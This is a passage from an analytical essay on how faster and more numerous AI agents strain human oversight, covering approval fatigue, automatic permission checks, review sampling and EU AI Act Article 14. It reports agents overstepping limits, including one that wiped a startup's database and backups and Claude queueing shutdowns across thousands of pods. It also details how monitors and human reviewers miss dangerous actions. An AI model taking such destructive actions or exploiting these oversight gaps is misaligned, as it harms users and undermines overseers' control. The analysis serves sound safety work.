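| One, which takes 5 minutes | 20.3 minutes | 13.2 minutes | 1.5 times |
| Every call, at 10 seconds each | 35.3 minutes | 28.2 minutes | 1.3 times |

An ultrafast agent saves about seven minutes in every row. Approving every call adds 20 minutes, so an ultrafast agent with approvals takes almost twice as long as a standard agent without them.

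A buyer in a hurry therefore has a strong reason to drop the approvals. Upgrading from standard to Ultrafast makes the unsupervised task 1.9 times as fast, at six times the price per token. Dropping approvals makes the ultrafast agent 3.4 times as fast at no extra charge. It would make the standard agent only 2.3 times as fast, so the incentive to drop approvals grows with the speed of the model.

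Many users already let agents run without approval. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people new to Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. Token speed is unlikely to be the main reason for the increase, since most of the data predate fast mode, and people also tire of approving actions. Long tasks also make step-by-step approval less practical. On Anthropic's API, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with only 67% on complex ones.

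Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still supervise the agent, but now step in when something goes wrong instead of approving each action. That is probably right, but stepping in works only if the person is quick enough. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves time for a ten-second response. If it ran 1.9 times as fast, as in the example, it would last about 24 seconds.

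### Which actions need a person

Very few actions need approval, which is the best argument for keeping approvals despite the pressure against them. Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from its API, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. In the 120-call task, that is about one call. Approving it in ten seconds loses 2% of the time that Ultrafast saves, while taking five minutes loses 70%. A company that pays for speed and wants to keep approvals therefore needs someone ready to answer.

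OpenAI's engineers work in a similar way when they use Ultrafast during outages. OpenAI says the engineers remain responsible for judgment and deployment. In the earlier example of an outage costing $10,000 an hour, a two-minute review before deployment would cost about $330, a small part of the $3,000 or more that faster diagnosis saved.

The 0.8% figure is only a rough guide. Claude judged each call in isolation, and Anthropic couldn't always tell whether an action was real or part of a test. Whether an action can be undone also depends on the system that receives it. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Railway kept PocketOS's backups on the same volume as the live data, and its software deleted both without asking for confirmation. With separate backups, PocketOS could have restored the data.

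It is therefore safer to let the service that receives a call decide whether the call needs approval than to let the agent decide. Some services already do this. *Commit distance*, a newsletter from the software company TinyFish, reports that GitHub's cloud agent can't merge its own code changes by default, though administrators can turn this rule off. GitLab's rules for agents depend on whether a call reads, writes or deletes.

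Requiring human approval only for rare, irreversible actions doesn't prevent the harm that builds up from many small ones. Knight could have reversed any one of its mistaken trades at little cost, but not all 4 million. Approvals therefore work best alongside automatic limits on the combined size of an agent's actions.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act will require providers to design AI systems classed as high-risk so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The oversight measures must match each system's risks, autonomy and context.

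The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for unexpected behaviour and interpret its output. They must also be able to override or reverse that output, and to bring the system to a safe stop with a button or similar procedure. The article requires two people to confirm a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work. For other high-risk systems, it does not require approval of individual actions.

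Article 14 also sets no reaction time. A stop button may formally satisfy one part of the article even if the agent usually finishes before anyone can press it. But it would be hard to argue that people can "effectively" oversee such a system unless it also has automatic halts, reversible changes or approvals for its riskiest actions.

The article also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act puts too much responsibility on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Speed could be one of those causes, because a person with ten seconds to approve an action has little choice but to trust the agent.

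None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. According to the National Law Review, the rules for stand-alone systems were originally due to start in August 2026, and these systems include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An ordinary coding agent is not on that list, but an agent that screens job applicants probably is.

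Systems on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. It is unclear whether running the same system eight times as fast would count as a significant change.

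## Human oversight when agents are cheap and many

Slower agents give a supervisor more time to react. They are also cheaper to run, but if the buyer spends the savings on more agents, the supervisor has more to read.

Suppose a company spends $3,000 an hour on output from GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's list prices. The table uses the token speeds from Codex and a reading speed of 238 words a minute, or about 19,000 tokens an hour.

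| Tier | Price per million tokens | Tokens per hour | Agents writing at once | People needed to read everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultrafast | $300 | 10 million | 9 | 525 |
| Fast | $100 | 30 million | 110 | 1,600 |
| Standard | $50 | 60 million | 440 | 3,150 |
| Batch | $25 | 120 million | No set speed | 6,300 |

An ultrafast agent writes fast enough to keep 57 readers busy, and a standard agent enough for 7. Each standard agent is easier to follow, but the same budget buys six times as much text at standard speed as at ultrafast speed. Batch processing doubles the volume again, though it suits few agents.

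Agents with long histories would write less for the same money, because their input is billed too. In the earlier example with 88,000 tokens of cached history, output was only a fifth of the bill. But the table includes only reading time, and checking takes longer. In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts took about 24 times as long to review a draft as GPT-5 took to write it, so one agent working without a break would keep about 24 reviewers busy.

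A person needs about 53 hours to read a million tokens. At $30 an hour, that costs nearly $1,600, more than 30 times what OpenAI charges to generate them at standard speed. Paying people to read everything agents write would be too expensive, so supervisors have to choose what to read.

### How people supervise agents now

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also work. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. They set limits on it beforehand, agreed on a plan with it and reviewed the code afterwards. Most gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so they had little need to watch. The interviews took place in mid-2025, and agents now take on longer jobs.

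In data Anthropic published in February 2026, the longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic's own staff went from intervening 5.4 times per session in August 2025 to 3.3 times in December, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Some of the decline in supervision is therefore probably a reasonable response to better agents.

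Many users have also stopped approving individual commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any code to run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

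In August, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for individual and team subscribers. An automatic check reviews each tool call and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who keeps three or four such sessions running and checks on them when needed. When the work affects other teams, the engineer goes back to reviewing each step.

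Contributors to public software projects submit changes as pull requests, which maintainers can review before merging them into the code. The projects keep a record of these reviews. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that agents had written for popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Other agents did all the reviewing for 59% of the pull requests that had one. People were therefore recorded as reviewing only about 16% of the total, although maintainers may have read others without commenting.

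Projects seem to choose which of agents' changes to review by how risky they look. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), projects that sometimes skipped review skipped it for 69% of agents' changes to tests, 41% of their reorganisations of existing code and 25% of their bug fixes. The same projects skipped review for 8% to 14% of changes written by people, whatever the type of change. Review of agents' work has become more common since mid-2025.

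Skipping review of tests is worrying because a pass is much weaker evidence that code is correct when nobody has checked the tests. Many of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, and some read the test results instead of the code.

### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Claude Code users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, because most commands are safe. But they reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, so they are willing to object when the question seems worth their attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the high approval rate to "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop looking closely at what they approve.

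Anthropic tested whether 1,053 paid testers would reject a dangerous command while working on coding tasks. The testers didn't know which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

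The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose, and Anthropic published the result to support a change to its product. Developers protecting their own database would probably catch more dangerous commands, but even if they caught three times as many, they would miss more than half.

Even an attentive user couldn't properly judge some approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt gave too little information, usually because it showed a command without its effects. For example, a short command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the script to run.

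*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) connects the difficulty of overseeing AI agents to decades of research on automation. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they have to step in. Later studies found that people monitor reliable systems less closely, lose track of what those systems are doing and accept their suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong.

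More reliable agents make this worse because supervisors see errors less often. If a supervisor reviews 200 actions a day and one in 1,000 contains a serious error, the supervisor sees an average of one error per five-day week. If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, that falls to one every ten weeks, and the supervisor spends the time in between approving correct work.

Mitchell and colleagues conclude that oversight wears down the people who do it. They recommend rotating supervisors, training them to recognise fatigue and adding pauses at important points. Short-term loss of attention is better established than long-term loss of skill. Their evidence that supervising AI agents erodes skill is still thin, since much of it comes from other kinds of automation or from people using chatbots.

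People also can't easily tell when their own supervision has failed. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people did programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed visibly, and sometimes it had a defect that the available checks didn't catch. Participants readily found the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, even when they felt confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect and misread it. A manager who measures oversight by clicks, time on screen or the reviewer's own confidence could therefore be misled.

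Supervision can still help when a person has only one agent to watch. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web-browsing agent were less likely to fall for manipulative page designs in 14 of 16 tasks, often because they stopped the agent when it did something unexpected. But they gave less attention to the rest of the page, and eight said they missed some of the agent's actions because the screen changed too quickly. A person supervising hundreds of agents can't watch each one that closely.

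### Choosing which actions to check

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes the job of supervising many agents as deciding which ones deserve attention. This requires clear rules for when an agent must stop and ask.

One such rule is to ask for human approval only when an action can't be undone. At 150 tokens per tool call, the standard agents in the $3,000 example make about 400,000 calls an hour. If 0.8% of those are irreversible, as in Anthropic's API data, people have to approve 3,200 an hour. At ten seconds each, that takes nine people instead of 3,150.

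But each of the nine would face a new decision every ten seconds and reach 50 prompts in less than nine minutes. After 50 prompts, Anthropic's testers caught only 5% of dangerous commands. If each decision took five minutes, the company would need about 270 people. When a company runs many agents, even a narrow approval rule can therefore require more attention than its staff can give, unless the company also finds ways to make irreversible actions reversible.

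### Sampling

Instead of checking every task, supervisors can read a random sample. If a share f of tasks contains a fault, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of n is

1 − (1 − f)^n.

If 1% of tasks have faults, a sample of 300 tasks has a 95% chance of including at least one faulty task. The sample doesn't have to grow with the number of agents. If each task takes 18,400 tokens, as in the earlier 100-step example, the standard agents could complete about 26,000 tasks in an eight-hour day. Reading 300 of them in full would take 36 people a full eight-hour day.

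The formula assumes that reviewers recognise every fault they read. If they noticed only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, they would need to sample about 2,200 tasks. Reading a small sample carefully may therefore be more useful than skimming a large one.

Random sampling is a good way to measure how often agents make a common mistake. It protects poorly against a single disaster, because reading 1% of the work gives at most a 1% chance of finding one particular harmful act. Supervisors can improve the odds by sampling more heavily from risky work, such as payments or changes to live systems, if they know which work is risky.

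### Reviewing results and summaries

Reviewing only the finished result is much quicker than following every step. If a task of 18,400 tokens ends in 1,000 tokens of new code, the reviewer has about a twentieth as much to read, though the code may still take a long time to understand. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they hadn't written was harder to change, and that they had to review everything again after each fix because the agent might have altered other parts. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code.

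The result also doesn't show how the agent produced it. An agent may copy private data while writing a correct report, and someone who reads only the report won't find out. Many developers therefore relied on the agent's plan to understand what it had done, although an agent can depart from its plan.

People can review summaries of an agent's steps instead of every step, but summaries can hide important errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people using a web-browsing agent. In the first, participants supervised several tasks at once using the agent's normal display, which listed its steps with summaries in between. They and the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One participant trusted a log that listed three items in a shopping cart, although the agent had added only two.

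The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, partly because a sensible-looking process persuaded them that the answer was right. They found the most with a summary that set out the task's requirements. The third study tested an interface that also listed the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it, but their final judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than people using the old display.

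These studies are too small to measure the effects precisely. Still, they suggest that a good summary mainly saves time, and that supervisors should compare some summaries with the full record to see what gets left out.

### AI systems that read first

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can keep up with the volume of the agents' work. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers, and that rate didn't change with the length of the session.

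Anthropic's counts also show what happens when people and the automatic check work together.

| Who blocked the dangerous command | Number of commands |
|---|---|
| Both the tester and the automatic check | 137 |
| Only the automatic check | 800 |
| Only the tester | 6 |
| Neither | 110 |

Having a person also review every decision would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that the check missed, so these were probably harder for people to recognise too. A second reviewer adds little if it misses the same things as the first. Some developers trust an answer more when two different agents agree on it, but agreement is weaker evidence when the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

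Data from real use support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work, and a model graded the sessions.

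Willison agrees that automatic review is better than constant prompts, but points out that it still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. False alarms also matter at the scale of the $3,000 example. Suppose one in 10,000 of the 400,000 hourly calls is dangerous. The check would stop about 36 of those 40 calls and miss 4. If it also stopped 1% of the safe calls, it would raise about 4,000 false alarms an hour. Only one alarm in 112 would then be real, which could cause the same fatigue in reviewers as the original prompts. If it stopped 0.1% of the safe calls instead, one alarm in 12 would be real.

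Auto mode avoids some of this work because, when an action is blocked, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue instead of going straight to the user. But people then see fewer of the check's decisions and have less chance to notice its mistakes.

AI review of finished code has a weaker record. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) studied 3,109 pull requests and found that projects merged 45% of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68% of those reviewed only by people. It also examined 98 unmerged requests that only AI had reviewed. In 60% of them, at most 30% of the AI's comments were useful. Merge rates are a poor measure of a review's accuracy, since a good reviewer should reject bad code. Maintainers may also have left AI to review the changes they cared least about.

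Someone therefore has to check the AI reviewer, but they don't have to read everything it reads. A company can insert known errors and count how many the reviewer finds, as Anthropic did with its testers. The result applies only to errors like the inserted ones, so the company also needs people to check a random sample for new kinds.

### What slow running gives a reviewer

Running agents more slowly gives their human overseers more to read only if the buyer spends the savings on more work.

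Nine ultrafast agents write 10 million tokens in an hour for $3,000. At standard speed, they could write the same amount overnight, in eight hours, for $500. The $2,500 saved would pay for 83 hours of review at $30 an hour, enough to read about 16% of what the agents wrote, or all of their results if those were short.

Review also adds proportionally less time to longer jobs. An hour of checking doubles the wait for a one-hour job but adds only an eighth to the wait for an eight-hour job. If a job finishes at 3 a.m. and nobody needs the result until the afternoon, checking it in the morning delays nothing. Nuro, a company that develops self-driving vehicles, already runs research agents overnight and has their code ready for review by morning.

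Holding the results works only if the agents' actions can wait. An overnight agent can prepare a hundred emails for approval, but if it sends them as it goes, the morning review comes too late. An early mistake can also waste the whole night if the agent builds everything else on it. Briefly checking the plan or the first results in the evening would often prevent that. Claude Code users already look at plans more critically than at individual commands.

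If agents finish more work each night than people can review each day, unreviewed work piles up, and reviewers come under pressure to approve it without reading it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls this condition "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before anything visibly fails. Anthropic's business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, so better tools for running agents can lengthen the review queue.

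### Many slow agents can still act quickly

A supervisor has more time to react to one standard-speed agent than to one ultrafast agent, but not when supervising 440 standard agents at once. Together, the standard agents make about 110 tool calls a second, compared with 19 for ultrafast agents costing the same $3,000 an hour. If the supervisor takes ten seconds to respond, the standard agents make about 1,100 calls in that time, and the ultrafast ones make 190.

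Agents running on one model with the same instructions may all misread a rule in the same way. Each might then make one small, reversible change, such as lowering a price or deleting a file that looks unused. A person watching any one of them might see nothing wrong, as in the flash crash.

A single agent can also affect many machines at once. In a long session inside Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods, the units a computer cluster uses to run programs. It also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The automatic check flagged the commands before they ran.

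*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks might not work for agents that take irreversible actions or operate in situations nobody planned for. Changes to the same files are also harder to undo when several agents have made them, because later work may depend on them.

Automatic limits therefore have to cover all the agents together. If the earlier limit of six deletions a minute applied to each agent separately, 440 agents could delete 2,640 files a minute without any of them breaking it.
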